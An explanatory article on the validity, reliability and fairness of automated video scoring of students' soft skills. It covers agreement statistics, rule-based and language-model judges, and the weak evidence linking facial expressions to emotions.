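# Automated scoring of communication, creativity and other soft skills from video: validity and fairness for learners

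## Soft skills, recorded tasks and the terms for judging a score

Automated scoring of soft skills means using software to rate a general ability, such as communication, collaboration or creativity, from a recording of a person doing a task. The task may be a presentation, a mock interview or a group conversation. Some schools, universities and testing companies are building such systems for learners, though much of the research behind them comes from job interviews and clinical training.

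For example, a first-year student might use a laptop to record a two-minute presentation in response to a written prompt. Software transcribes the speech, measures some features of the voice and the picture, and rates the presentation against a rubric, a written scale that describes the performance needed for each score. Shortly afterwards, the student sees "Communication: 3 out of 6" and a suggestion to look at the camera more.

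The undergraduate presentation rubric in *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (2026) covers content, slides, voice and tone, body language, eye contact with the audience, ability to capture attention and handling of questions. A student recording a two-minute version alone with a webcam has no audience to look at and nobody asking questions. A score from that recording would therefore rest on a narrower performance than the rubric describes, whether a person or software assigned it.

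### Why schools want these scores

A soft skill is a general ability, as distinct from knowledge of a subject. Educators also use "durable skills" and "21st-century skills" to mean roughly the same thing. In *The Value of Soft Skills in the Labor Market*, Deming wrote that the term "soft skills" itself shows how little economists understand about these abilities and how to measure them. In a 2017 survey that Deming cites, employers named the ability to work in a team more often than any other attribute.

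Many American states and districts have written a "portrait of a graduate", a public statement of what school leavers should be able to do. Education Week (2026) counted the words in these portraits and found that creativity and collaboration each appeared a little more than 200 times, about as often as academic proficiency. In ETS's *What Durable Skills Measurement Looks Like in 2026* (2026), Danielle Eisenberg, who runs a skills programme at that large American testing organisation, cites research in which 83% of educators said their schools emphasise durable skills, but only 24% had the tools to measure them. ETS has an interest in this gap because it is building such tools, but nobody seems to dispute that the gap exists.

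Written tests are a poor way to measure these skills. Center for Assessment's *Measuring Durable Skills* (2026), from an American group that advises states on testing, compares the problem to learning to drive, where a written exam shows that a person knows the rules but only a road test shows whether they can apply them. Questionnaires are cheap, but they ask students to rate themselves, and students judge themselves against their classmates. In one study described in Center for Assessment's *Measuring Durable Competencies* (2026), students with higher-achieving classmates reported lower self-regulation. As a compromise, the international PISA study in 2015 had students solve problems with simulated teammates, but the teammates followed a script and the students replied by multiple choice.

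Eisenberg objects to standardisation as well as to the format. Collaboration in a science lab looks different from collaboration on a community project, and when testers strip out the setting to make scores comparable, the resulting number "no longer measures the actual capacity you cared about". The same objection applies to a video task that gives everybody one prompt, one webcam and two minutes, because that task is also standardised.

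### From speech forms to language-model judges

Human scoring of communication came before automated scoring. In 1990 a committee of the US National Communication Association began work on a standard form for rating student speeches, and *The Competent Speaker Speech Evaluation Form* (Morreale, Moore and colleagues, 2007) is its second edition. A rater judges eight competencies as unsatisfactory, satisfactory or excellent, worth one to three points each, so a speech scores between 8 and 24. Four competencies concern preparation, such as choosing a topic and organising the material. The other four concern delivery: language, vocal variety, pronunciation and grammar, and physical behaviour. The manual warns users not to generalise from public speaking to conversation in pairs or groups, and the same caution applies to a webcam score labelled "communication".

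ETS tried to turn this sort of rating into something it could use at scale. Joe, Kitchen and colleagues (2015), in *A Prototype Public Speaking Skills Assessment*, found that even expert raters had trouble agreeing on some dimensions, and concluded that the tasks, rubrics and rater training all needed heavy investment first. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Designing An Automated Assessment of Public Speaking Skills Using Multimodal Cues*, recorded 17 speakers on four tasks with microphones, cameras and 3D motion capture. Their model was multimodal, meaning that it combined what the speakers said, how they said it and how they moved. It predicted the human ratings better than chance, but a sample of 17 speakers is too small to show much more than that the idea is feasible.

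Interview researchers had more recordings. *Automated Analysis and Prediction of Job Interview Performance* (2015) used 138 mock interviews, averaging 4.7 minutes, with Massachusetts Institute of Technology students who were looking for internships. The system used facial expression, wording and the sound of the voice, and for some traits, such as excitement and friendliness, its predictions correlated at 0.75 or higher with human ratings. The participants were learners, but they all attended one very selective university.

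In *Automated Video Interview Judgment on a Large-Sized Corpus Collected Online*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues paid 260 online workers across the United States to answer eight interview questions by webcam, with two minutes for each answer, and kept 1,891 videos. Their software then predicted whether each answer fell in the higher-rated or lower-rated half. On personality ratings, the transcript alone gave an F-measure of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Facial and head movement alone reached about 0.55 on some traits and did no better than chance on the rest. On the hiring recommendation, words and voice did about equally well, and combining them did not improve the result. A system that analyzes video can therefore get nearly all its accuracy from the words.

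The newest approach is the language-model judge, a large language model that scores a performance against a rubric, usually from the transcript. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), 188 people aged 18 to 25 worked through group tasks with AI teammates, and a Gemini model scored their collaboration from the transcripts alone. *Enhancing Public Speaking Skills in Engineering Students Through AI* (2025) describes a system in which other software measures voice and non-verbal cues (visible or audible behaviour other than words) in ten-second segments, and the model uses those measurements with the transcript to score one rubric item at a time. *OASIS* (2026) reports that its rubric-based grading platform has handled more than 7,000 encounters in live use since autumn 2023, with human review throughout.

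### Reliability, agreement and validity

Reliability is how far a score stays the same across occasions, tasks or raters when the skill has not changed. If the student records the same talk on Tuesday and again on Thursday, with no practice in between, a 3 followed by a 5 would suggest the score is unreliable. Many scoring models return an identical number every time they process the same file, but that doesn't guarantee the same score for Thursday's file, which has different light and a different opening sentence. Language-model judges can even give different scores to the same material. Globerson and colleagues had their model rate each turn of a conversation 20 times and, where it found evidence every time, kept the most common score. Reliability is also harder to check for a two-minute talk because, like an essay, it lacks the many separate items that analysts can check against each other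 in an ordinary test. Debelak and Ziegler (2026) raise this problem for essays in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*.

Agreement is a narrower term for how closely two raters, human or machine, match in their scores for the same performances. The figure depends heavily on which statistic a researcher picks. The table shows invented scores for five learners on a six-point scale, including the student from the opening example (Learner C).

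| Learner | Human score | Machine score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 4 |
| E | 6 | 5 |

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Here it is 1.00, because subtracting a point from every score doesn't change their order or spacing. Yet the machine's score never matches the human's. If the pass mark is 4, learner C passes on the human's score but fails on the machine's.

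Quadratically weighted kappa does fall because of the missing point. It squares the gap between the two scores, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss, and compares the average squared gap with the average from randomly pairing the same scores. In the table every squared gap is 1, and random pairing gives an average of 5. Kappa is one minus the ratio of these averages, 1 − 1/5, or 0.80. Plain kappa, which credits only exact matches, is −0.19, which is worse than chance.

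Intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people being rated. Its several forms include consistency, which ignores a constant gap between raters and gives 1.00 for the table, and absolute agreement, which counts that gap as error and gives 0.83.

Published reliability figures also depend on the form of the ICC and the number of raters averaged. Chen and colleagues report an ICC of 0.79 for hiring recommendations averaged over five raters, which the standard conversion puts at about 0.43 for a single rater. They used the consistency form, so the figure would be the same if one rater were a full point harsher than the rest. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, report 0.67 for averaged ratings of 511 college students'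 mock video interviews. Their form counts differences in harshness as error, so the lower figure does not show that their raters were worse.

Validity is how far evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, so a test cannot be valid in general. Here the interpretation concerns a construct, a quality such as creativity that the test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. Agreement between automated scores and human ratings supports that interpretation only as far as the human ratings capture the construct. If teachers tend to give long talks high marks, a program that counts words will agree with them fairly well even though it measures only length.

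### Group differences, bias and fairness

The common reference on these questions is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies in education, psychology and measurement write jointly. The current edition dates from 2014. It has been free to read since 2021, according to *Testing Standards* from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), one of the three bodies.

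A group difference is a gap between the average scores of two groups. NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) quotes the *Standards* as saying that such a gap "should trigger heightened scrutiny for possible sources of test bias" but does not prove bias. The statement defended college admissions tests against a call to drop them and attributed the gaps in those tests to unequal educational opportunity. That attribution is a causal claim and needs its own evidence. A gap on a new video test could come from unequal teaching, the software, or both.

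Measurement bias is systematic error that gives different scores to groups with the same level of skill. Booth and colleagues use height to distinguish bias from a real difference between groups. A tape measure that shows men to be taller on average is not biased, but one that added two centimetres only for men would be. They trace bias to two sources, contamination and deficiency. A score is contaminated when something irrelevant affects it, such as lighting or accent; testers call the result construct-irrelevant variance. A score is deficient when it misses something relevant, as a transcript-only score of presentation skill does if the skill includes delivery. Both can occur together. In their example, a system learns to judge candidates from tone of voice and non-verbal behaviour using only white speakers. For everyone else, it will miss the patterns that signal competence and reward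 patterns that don't apply.

Either fault can also affect everybody equally, as in the invented machine above, and then the score is inaccurate without being biased. If the machine instead matched the human exactly for A, B and D and took a point only from C and E, who share an accent, it would make two errors instead of five, and its weighted kappa would rise from 0.80 to 0.89. If the human scores are right, this version is biased even though it agrees better with the human.

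Human scoring can have the same problem. Morreale and colleagues state in their manual that the speech form is free of cultural bias because raters judge each behaviour by its fit to "audience and occasion". That is an instruction to raters, and whether they follow it has to be tested. ETS tries to address the problem earlier, in its skill definitions, by separating what collaboration requires, such as responding to one another, from what varies by community, such as whether people disagree openly. Under these definitions, a system that rewarded only outspoken people would be contaminated.

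Fairness is a judgement about whether the measurement, and the use made of it, treats people acceptably. For Booth and colleagues, this judgement rests on values, so people can still disagree after seeing the data. ETS defines fairness more narrowly in its guidelines for test writers, as the extent to which inferences and actions based on scores are valid for different groups, which makes it largely a question for data. The broader sense suits video scoring better, since a student may reasonably object to software judging their face even if its errors are equal across groups. An algorithm can also be biased and still seem fairer to many people. Booth and colleagues describe a hypothetical admissions algorithm that takes account of applicants' race, and could thereby admit more Black students while meeting or beating the college's targets for grades. Many people would call that outcome fairer,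 even though the algorithm is biased by the measurement definition because race is no part of academic ability.

### Practice, grades and admissions

The speech manual offers one form for grading, advising students, placing them in or out of a course and reporting to institutions, but each use needs different evidence. According to Center for Assessment, an assessment system that supports classroom teaching can favour rich evidence tied to its setting, while one that issues statewide credentials needs more standardisation so that people can compare the results.

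When the score is used for practice, the student with the 3 can try looking at the camera, ask a teacher whether it helped, or ignore the advice. A constant one-point error hardly matters to a student who only compares this week's score with last week's. But the score should change when the skill changes, and students who follow the advice should become better speakers in front of actual people. Even high agreement with human raters cannot show that the advice has this effect.

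When a score is used as a grade, a learner can fail because it is one point too low. The school therefore needs evidence that the scores themselves are accurate, as well as the ranking of learners, that a different prompt on a different day would have given much the same result, and that errors do not fall mainly on one group. Center for Assessment reports that experts still caution against using measures of these skills for high-stakes decisions about students, and that evidence on the validity, reliability and fairness of AI-based measures is only emerging.

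Using the scores in admissions adds the assumption that applicants who score higher will do better later, and someone has to check this against how admitted students actually do. It also gives applicants a reason to find out what the software measures and rehearse exactly that. For example, a student who has learned to look into the camera for two minutes may gain a point without communicating any better.

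## How a recording becomes a score

A score such as "Communication: 3 out of 6" depends on what the software measures in a student's talk and how much each measurement counts. Developers can make these decisions themselves and write them as rules, have a statistical model learn them from existing human ratings, or give a language model the rubric and ask it for a score.

*A Multimodal Framework for Explainable Evaluation of Soft Skills in Educational Environments* (Guerrero-Sosa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that scores undergraduates' communication, creativity and decision-making using rules the researchers wrote. They tried it on 49 students in Spain and Mexico. The system is a useful example because readers can follow much of the process from recording to score and see where the published description stops.

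### What the software measures

The system handles sound and picture separately. Speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript, and another program measures prosody (the pitch, rhythm and loudness of speech). From the picture, the system detects a face and any smile, gives each frame an emotion label, and uses 68 points on the face to estimate where the student is looking. It reduces all this to 17 measures.

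Early mistakes carry through to later steps. One measure, "originality", counts uncommon words in the transcript, so a student's score rises if the speech recogniser mishears a classmate's surname as a rare noun. Even with a perfect transcript, a student who gives a textbook account of heteroscedasticity will probably score higher than one who explains a new idea in everyday words. Rare words may go along with creative thinking in some tasks, but that would need evidence from the tasks being scored. The measure also rewards jargon, which many teachers would mark down under communication.

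The prosody measures come from MyProsody, a free software library that finds syllables by looking for peaks in loudness with a dip on either side. *My-Voice Analysis*, by Shahabks, documents a sister library and gives an example recording of 49.2 seconds, with 154 syllables, 22 pauses and 31.6 seconds of talking. Dividing the syllables by the full length gives a speech rate of about 3 per second, and dividing by the talking time gives an articulation rate of about 5. Pausing to think lowers a student's speech rate but not their articulation rate, so a designer who chooses between the two measures also decides whether such pauses lower the student's score.

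Some of the library's other outputs are harder to interpret. One function in the sister library returns a guess at the speaker's gender and a "mood of speech", which in the example is "Reading". Guerrero-Sosa and colleagues include a measure called "Mood" without explaining how they compute it. If it comes from a similar function, it may reflect whether the student sounds scripted more than how the student feels. PyPI's *MyProsody*, the library's page in the public index of Python software, describes the package as in an "initial state" and as comparing speech with that of native speakers. It gives no accuracy figures for any language, which is a problem for a trial in Spain and Mexico.

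The emotion labels are probably the least reliable input. *Deepface Emotion*, a page by the chipmaker NXP, describes one model that produces such labels, from the free DeepFace library. The model takes a 48-by-48-pixel greyscale picture of a face and returns a probability for each of seven labels, such as happy, sad and neutral. It picked the right label for 56.5% of 3,589 test images, which NXP considers a strong result for that difficult set. A well-lit webcam video may be easier, but *Whose Face Is It Anyway* (2026) reports that all five expression models tested on children were less accurate on natural faces than on posed ones.

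A two-minute video at 25 frames a second has 3,000 frames, but errors won't average out across them if the learner's eyebrows or a desk lamp cause the same mistake in every frame. The emotion labels that models are tested against are also uncertain. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026) uses a collection of 16,372 video clips in which ten people voted on the emotion in each clip. For about a quarter of the clips, no emotion got six or more votes. It tests models on 11,697 clips, and the ten voters were unanimous on only 3,114 of them. Whether an expression reveals what a person feels is a separate question.

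Smiles are easier to detect than emotions, but it isn't obvious how they should affect a score. A student presenting on road deaths should probably not smile much, and a nervous student may smile throughout. A rule that rewards smiling would score both students wrongly unless it also accounted for the topic.

Estimating gaze from facial points takes an extra step. The free library Dlib places 68 points along the jaw, eyebrows, nose, mouth and eyelids, but none on the pupil. Software that starts from these points therefore has to find the dark part of the eye inside the eyelid outline and compare its position with the corners of the eye. Reflections on glasses or a dim room can interfere with this step. Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAHBU* that older methods of placing facial points also work poorly on turned heads and partly covered faces.

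Even a perfect gaze estimate needs interpreting. A laptop's camera sits above the screen, so a student who looks at a listener's face on the screen appears to be looking down, while a student who reads a script taped beside the lens appears to be making good eye contact.

### From measures to a label

For this step, Guerrero-Sosa and colleagues use fuzzy logic, which lets a measurement belong partly to a category. An ordinary cut-off would class a student's gaze as either focused or unfocused, whereas fuzzy logic might class it as focused to degree 0.6. Experts write rules of the form "if A is high and B is low, then C is high", and software works out how far each rule applies. In some places the system uses a weighted average instead. Each skill gets a label on a scale from Low to High, and a language model writes these results up as a report.

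The paper doesn't give enough detail to recalculate a real student's decision-making label. Its three sample rules don't connect into a chain from the measures to a skill, and it omits the cut-offs and the membership functions, the curves that convert a measurement into a degree of membership. The example here therefore uses an invented rule, invented numbers and the usual arithmetic. The rule is that decision-making is High if gaze is focused and pauses are few, and Medium otherwise.

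Suppose the degree to which a student counts as "focused" rises evenly from 0 when they look at the camera 50% of the time to 1 when they look at it 90% of the time. The degree to which their pauses count as "few" falls evenly from 1 at 10 pauses a minute to 0 at 30. Our student looks at the camera 74% of the time and pauses 14 times a minute.

- Gaze is focused to degree (74 − 50) / 40 = 0.6.
- Pauses are few to degree (30 − 14) / 20 = 0.8.
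- For "and", fuzzy logic usually takes the smaller number, so High applies to degree 0.6 and Medium gets the remaining 0.4.
- If High is worth 3 and Medium 2, the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, and the nearest label is High.

If the expert had put the top of the "focused" range at 100% instead of 90%, the same video would give (74 − 50) / 50 = 0.48, the score would fall to 2.48, and the label would become Medium. I can't think of a principle that settles which end point is correct, and a careful expert could have chosen either.

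Small measurement errors can also change the label. Under the original rule, if the gaze estimate drops from 74% to 66%, a difference of less than ten seconds in a two-minute talk, the score is 2.4 and the label is again Medium.

A student who hardly looks at the camera (degree 0.1) but rarely pauses (degree 1) would score 0.1 under the "and" rule but 0.55 under an equally weighted average, which lets fluent speech make up for little eye contact. Choosing between the two methods means taking a position on what decision-making is. Neither input in this invented rule measures the quality of the decision, and a student who is weighing two options carefully may pause more. Any system that relies heavily on smiles, gaze and pauses runs the same risk of scoring behaviour that doesn't reflect the skill.

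### The trial in Spain and Mexico

Of the 49 students, 10 took machine learning in 2022, 18 took it in 2023, and 21 took human-computer interaction. The last group had three tasks, with results for 21, 10 and 21 students respectively. Guerrero-Sosa and colleagues correlated the system's scores for each skill with instructors' marks for the work. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.94.

A correlation from ten people is a very rough estimate. Its uncertainty is usually calculated with Fisher's method, which converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of students. For communication in the 2022 machine-learning group, r is 0.57 and n is 10, so z is 0.648 and its standard error is 0.378. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.093 to 1.388, which converts back to correlations from −0.09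 to 0.88. The data are therefore consistent with both a very close relationship between the system's scores and the marks and no relationship at all.

The table applies the same calculation to the lowest and highest correlations in the trial, and to 0.57, at each of the group sizes.

| Correlation | 10 students | 18 students | 21 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | −0.51 to 0.72 | −0.32 to 0.59 | −0.28 to 0.56 |
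| 0.57 | −0.09 to 0.88 | 0.14 to 0.82 | 0.18 to 0.80 |
| 0.94 | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.84 to 0.98 | 0.86 to 0.98 |

These intervals are approximate because the method assumes scores that vary smoothly, while the system assigns only a handful of labels. The correlation of 0.94 is the highest of several, and the highest of several small-sample correlations tends to be partly luck. If it were the only correlation measured, it would rule out a weak relationship even with ten students. If the true correlation were 0.60 in every group, correlations in samples of ten would typically range from about −0.05 to 0.89. Estimating a correlation of 0.57 to within roughly 0.1 either way would take about 180 students.

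Each student received a single overall mark for each task, and the study compared the system's scores for all three skills with that mark. A high correlation for creativity could therefore mean that the system detects creativity, or that it detects something else instructors reward, such as knowing the subject. Testing more students would not show which. Instructors would have to rate each skill separately, and the system's creativity scores would have to correlate more strongly with their creativity ratings than with their communication ratings.

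The marks in the machine-learning groups all fall between 82 and 89. On a different day, the instructor might have given some students one or two more marks, which could reorder much of the class and so change the correlation.

The system also scored some work from text alone, and all 31 of the resulting communication labels were Medium. Because these labels do not vary, they cannot distinguish good communicators from poor ones, and no correlation can be calculated from them.

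Guerrero-Sosa and colleagues do not report how many instructors did the marking, how well they agreed with each other, or whether they had seen the system's scores. The last omission matters most, because an instructor who has just read "Communication: High" may mark accordingly, which would inflate the agreement between instructor and system. The researchers begin by calling "the unbiased assessment of soft skills" a significant challenge, but they report no analysis by gender or nationality. With groups this small, such an analysis could have detected only very large differences.

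The trial shows that the software can label real student work. It gives weak evidence that the labels follow instructors' overall opinion of the work, and hardly any evidence that they measure three distinct skills.

### Learning the weights from human ratings

A statistical model uses arithmetic fitted to examples instead of the expert's rules. Researchers first collect recordings and have people rate them. Software then turns each recording into a list of numbers called features, usually written x. The human rating is written y. *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* contains both sensor recordings and rubric ratings.

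In the simplest version, the predicted rating is a constant plus each feature multiplied by a weight. With two features, it is w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The computer picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and human ratings across all the recordings. Larger models, such as neural networks, have many more weights and can fit curved relationships between features and ratings, but training still adjusts the weights to reduce the same kind of error.

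Suppose x₁ is the share of time spent looking at the camera, x₂ is pauses per minute, and the fitted formula is 2.55 + 2.5x₁ − 0.1x₂. The student from before, with values of 0.74 and 14, gets 2.55 + 1.85 − 1.40 = 3.0. A teacher gave the talk a 4, so the prediction error is one point. If the student had looked at the camera the whole time, the formula would give 3.65, which rounds to 4. A tip like "look at the camera more" can come from this kind of calculation. But the weight only reflects that raters tended to give higher scores to people who looked at the camera more, and those people may also have prepared better.

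Researchers then have to test the formula on people whose recordings were not used to fit it. When there are many features and few people, the error on the original recordings is almost useless as a test. A formula with 17 features and a constant has 18 adjustable numbers, so if it were fitted to the 18 students in the 2023 machine-learning group, it could generally reproduce their marks exactly, even if the marks were random. Researchers can limit this overfitting by penalising large weights, but they still need new people for the test, and no student should have recordings in both the training set and the test set.

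Expert rules have the advantage that they need no training examples and a small class cannot distort them. They reflect the experts' beliefs about which behaviour matters, whereas a fitted model learns its standard from the raters' scores. If the raters marked down a regional accent, and some feature of the voice reflects that accent, the model will learn to mark it down too, and doing so will lower its prediction error against their scores.

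### Giving a model the rubric

A language-model judge needs no weights fitted to the particular task. In *OASIS*, the medical-school grading platform, an evaluator fills in a spreadsheet row for each criterion, describing each score level and specifying whether the evidence should come from video, audio or text. Software combines the rows, typically 8 to 20 at a time, into a prompt, which goes to the model with the recording or transcript. The model replies in free prose, and a further step extracts the evidence, rationale and score for each criterion.

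The model's standards come partly from the rubric and instructions, which are visible, and partly from its training data, which includes many opinions about good speaking that no teacher at the school chose. Detailed criteria leave less room for those opinions. The OASIS developers report that a vague criterion such as "communicates effectively" produces unstable judgements however good the model is, and that changes in the wording of a prompt can shift the whole distribution of scores. A company that hosts a model can also change how the model behaves without renaming it, so a school could use the same rubric and the same named model for its autumn and spring classes and still grade them to different standards.

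The model also has to receive the behaviour it judges. SapienAI, the system in *Enhancing Public Speaking Skills in Engineering Students Through AI*, converts its measurements of voice and movement into text before passing them to the language model. For ten seconds of a talk, the model might receive the transcript, the posture label "Upright", a speech rate of 144 words per minute, a neutral face and a series of pitch labels such as "Normal, High, Low". The developers tried this on 20 undergraduates, who each gave a talk of about two minutes to four listeners.

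SapienAI labels a pitch value "High" if it falls in the top quarter of that speaker's own values, and "Low" if it falls in the bottom quarter. A speaker whose pitch barely moves will therefore get about as many "High" and "Low" labels as one whose pitch varies widely. This sensibly removes the difference between naturally high and low voices, but it also removes most of the difference between a monotone and a lively delivery, and vocal variety is one of the rubric items the model has to score.

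The prompt also defines how the model should interpret the cues. Under these definitions, upright posture indicates confidence and attentiveness, crossed arms signal defensiveness or reservation, and a neutral face means "Calm/Disengaged", although calm and disengaged are different states. The developers based the definitions on earlier research on emotion recognition and non-verbal communication. But because the definitions are in the prompt, the model is likely to treat them as facts about the student being recorded, which makes SapienAI more like the expert-rule system than it appears.

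SapienAI's rubric requires strong eye contact for the top score on non-verbal support, but the system doesn't measure gaze, so the model must either ignore that requirement or guess whether it was met. The OASIS developers' principle for such cases is that "a model should never score what it cannot perceive".

Sending the video itself to a model avoids translating it into labels first, but the model may still receive only part of it. Google's Gemini models process one frame per second by default, though some newer models can choose which frames, sound and transcript to load, according to *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation. At the default rate, a two-minute talk becomes 120 still pictures. A half-second nod has about an even chance of appearing in one of them, and in a single frame it looks like a tilted head. The OASIS developers treat scattered frames and continuous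 video as different test conditions, so a result for one does not apply to the other.

### Whether an explanation shows that a score is right

Guerrero-Sosa and colleagues use "explainable" in their title, and the word fits expert rules. If the invented rule above gives a student Medium "because your gaze was not focused enough", that explanation accurately describes how the software reached the label. The explanation can be accurate even if the gaze estimate is wrong, for example because the webcam sat on top of a second monitor, or if the rule itself is bad. The language model that writes the final report can introduce another error by giving a plausible reason that played no part in the calculation.

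A language-model judge does not provide a true account of how it calculated a score. The SapienAI prompt has the model give the score first and then a brief reason. A language model writes its answer in order, so unless it has reasoned beforehand, the score is already fixed when it starts writing the reason. OASIS has the model give evidence and a rationale before the score, so the reasoning can at least influence the result. One way to check an explanation is to delete the passage it cites and score the transcript again. If the score stays the same, the passage probably mattered less than the explanation implied.

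An explanation is most useful when it makes a claim people can check. One SapienAI student kept both hands still and overlapped for the whole talk. The model gave a 1, the human graders gave a 3, and the developers concluded that the model was more accurate. Anyone can watch the video and confirm that the hands did not move, but that does not show that the student deserved a 1. If the score was for non-verbal support, still hands fit a 2 at least as well, because the rubric describes a 1 as heavy reliance on notes and limited eye contact, and a 2 as some distracting or stiff elements. The graders may also have given credit for posture or eye contact, and the system did not measure eye contact.

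Explanations also affect human review. OASIS reviewers can filter the scores, read the rationales and accept many results at once, which the developers estimate cuts manual grading effort by 95 to 97%. Reviewers who save that much time probably don't watch most recordings in full, so for many scores they are presumably checking whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

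## What faces, gaze and gestures reveal

Suppose the student with the 3 smiles several times during the two-minute talk, and the software raises the communication score a little because of it. That decision could rest on any of four claims:

- The software can detect a smile.
- The smile shows that the student feels something, such as happiness or confidence.
- People watching the talk see that feeling in the smile.
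- The feeling, or the impression of it, bears on how well the student communicates.

Detecting a smile, inferring what the student felt and predicting how an audience will see it each require separate evidence. Software could find every smile in a recording without establishing whether the student was happy, and an audience could mistake an embarrassed smile for a confident one. A designer needs evidence about feelings if the feedback tells students that they were happy or confident, but not if smiles earn points because audiences like smiling speakers.

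### Detecting the smile

Researchers usually describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a catalogue of visible muscle movements. For a smile, coders record that the corners of the lips are pulled up, without deciding what the movement means.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed how well software detects facial movements. The software matched expert coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. When a 2017 contest tested 38 programs on everyday images, accuracy fell below 83%. The F-measure, which drops with both missed movements and false alarms, was under 0.65.

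Smiles are among the easier facial movements for software to score. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, recorded 163 Dutch speakers, on average 21 years old, who sat alone and told a camera about emotional events in their lives. Commercial software scored 25 facial and head movements from the images alone. The researchers compared its scores with a trained coder's on 264 short clips and kept only the movements with an F-measure of at least 0.65. Ten of the 25 passed, including the smile. There was only one coder, so some of the mismatches may be human errors.

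A learner on a webcam is in much the same position as those participants, but without the studio's controlled lighting. Software will therefore probably detect most of a learner's smiles, though error rates can differ between groups of people. It may not detect tightened lips or wrinkled noses as reliably.

### From the smile to the feeling

Emotion recognition software goes beyond detecting a smile and infers an emotion from it, which European Union law largely bans in schools. Barrett and colleagues call this a reverse inference. An experiment can show how often happy people smile, but a scoring system must estimate how likely a smiling person is to be happy.

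Those two numbers can differ widely. Imagine 100 students giving talks, 20 of whom are enjoying themselves. Half of those 20 smile, and so do a quarter of the other 80, out of nerves or politeness. Smiling is twice as common among the students enjoying themselves, but they make up only 10 of the 30 who smile. Software that labelled every smile "happy" would be wrong about two-thirds of the smiling students.

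Barrett and colleagues set four criteria for treating a smile as an expression of happiness. Reliability requires that happy people smile often (the term does not refer here to the consistency of a test score). Specificity requires that people who are not happy rarely smile. Generalisability requires both patterns to hold across studies, situations and cultures, and validity requires independent evidence that the people were happy. For reliability and specificity, the researchers count rates of 70% to 90% as strong support, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

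The evidence that facial expressions reliably show emotion is weak. Barrett and colleagues draw on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, covering happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On average, people showed the predicted expression 22% of the time when they felt the emotion, and the figure ranged from 11% to 35% across the six emotions. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.31.

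Angry people scowl about 25% of the time, according to Lisa Feldman Barrett in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, and people also scowl when they concentrate. The software might therefore label a student who is concentrating on a hard question as angry.

The meta-analysis gives no overall figure for specificity because most studies did not report how often an expression appears without its emotion. Individual studies suggest that smiles are not specific to happiness. *No smile like another* collected 80 smiles from people who were watching something amusing, posing on request, or listening to someone accuse them unfairly. Many researchers have treated wrinkles around the eyes as the mark of a happy smile, called a Duchenne smile, but the wrinkles did not reliably distinguish the happy smiles from the unhappy ones.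 Burgoon (2018) points out in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* that people also smile at frustrating tasks.

Happy people can also fail to smile. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, and interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did. *The other person's smiling amount affects one's smiling response during face-to-face conversations* also suggests that smiling depends on the social situation. A student alone with a laptop has nobody to smile at, so a low smile count may reflect being alone more than anything about the student.

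The validity criterion is the hardest to meet because researchers have no instrument that detects emotions such as happiness or anger. When people are angry, for example, their skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Experimenters therefore ask participants how they feel, or assume that something like a snake frightens them. Companies that sell emotion labels can likewise check them only against somebody's report or opinion.

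One objection is that ordinary people in laboratories may not show their feelings clearly. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) examined 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. Human coders recorded the facial movements because the automated coding made systematic mistakes.

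The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, and half of their scowls were in scenarios that weren't about anger. They expressed happiness more reliably, and their typical pose scored 0.50 for its match with the predicted expression, where 1 is a perfect match. But that expression was even less specific to happiness than the scowl was to anger. These were still photographs of people acting, so the exact percentages won't apply to a student who is talking, but students' faces are probably no easier to read than actors'.

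### The case for facial expressions

Many researchers think this picture is too bleak. They work in the tradition of Paul Ekman, whose basic emotion theory holds that a small set of emotions evolved with their own facial signals. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts a famous early test in which people in Papua New Guinea with no written language posed the face they would make if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised the poses with high accuracy. Recent work with posed faces also finds much in common across cultures. *The expression of awe* describes a five-country study in which participants shared 63% of the elements of an awe expression.

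Barrett and colleagues reply that a pose shows what people believe about expressions, and that spontaneous faces match the predictions less well. Unposed faces therefore provide more interesting evidence. Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used neural networks to examine 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each of 16 types of expression tended to occur in particular situations, such as weddings or sporting competitions, and 70% of that pattern held across 12 world regions.

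So much regularity would be hard to explain if facial movements were arbitrary. But the study links expressions with situations, not with what each person felt, and even when a pattern holds across millions of videos, the expressions of two guests at the same wedding can differ greatly.

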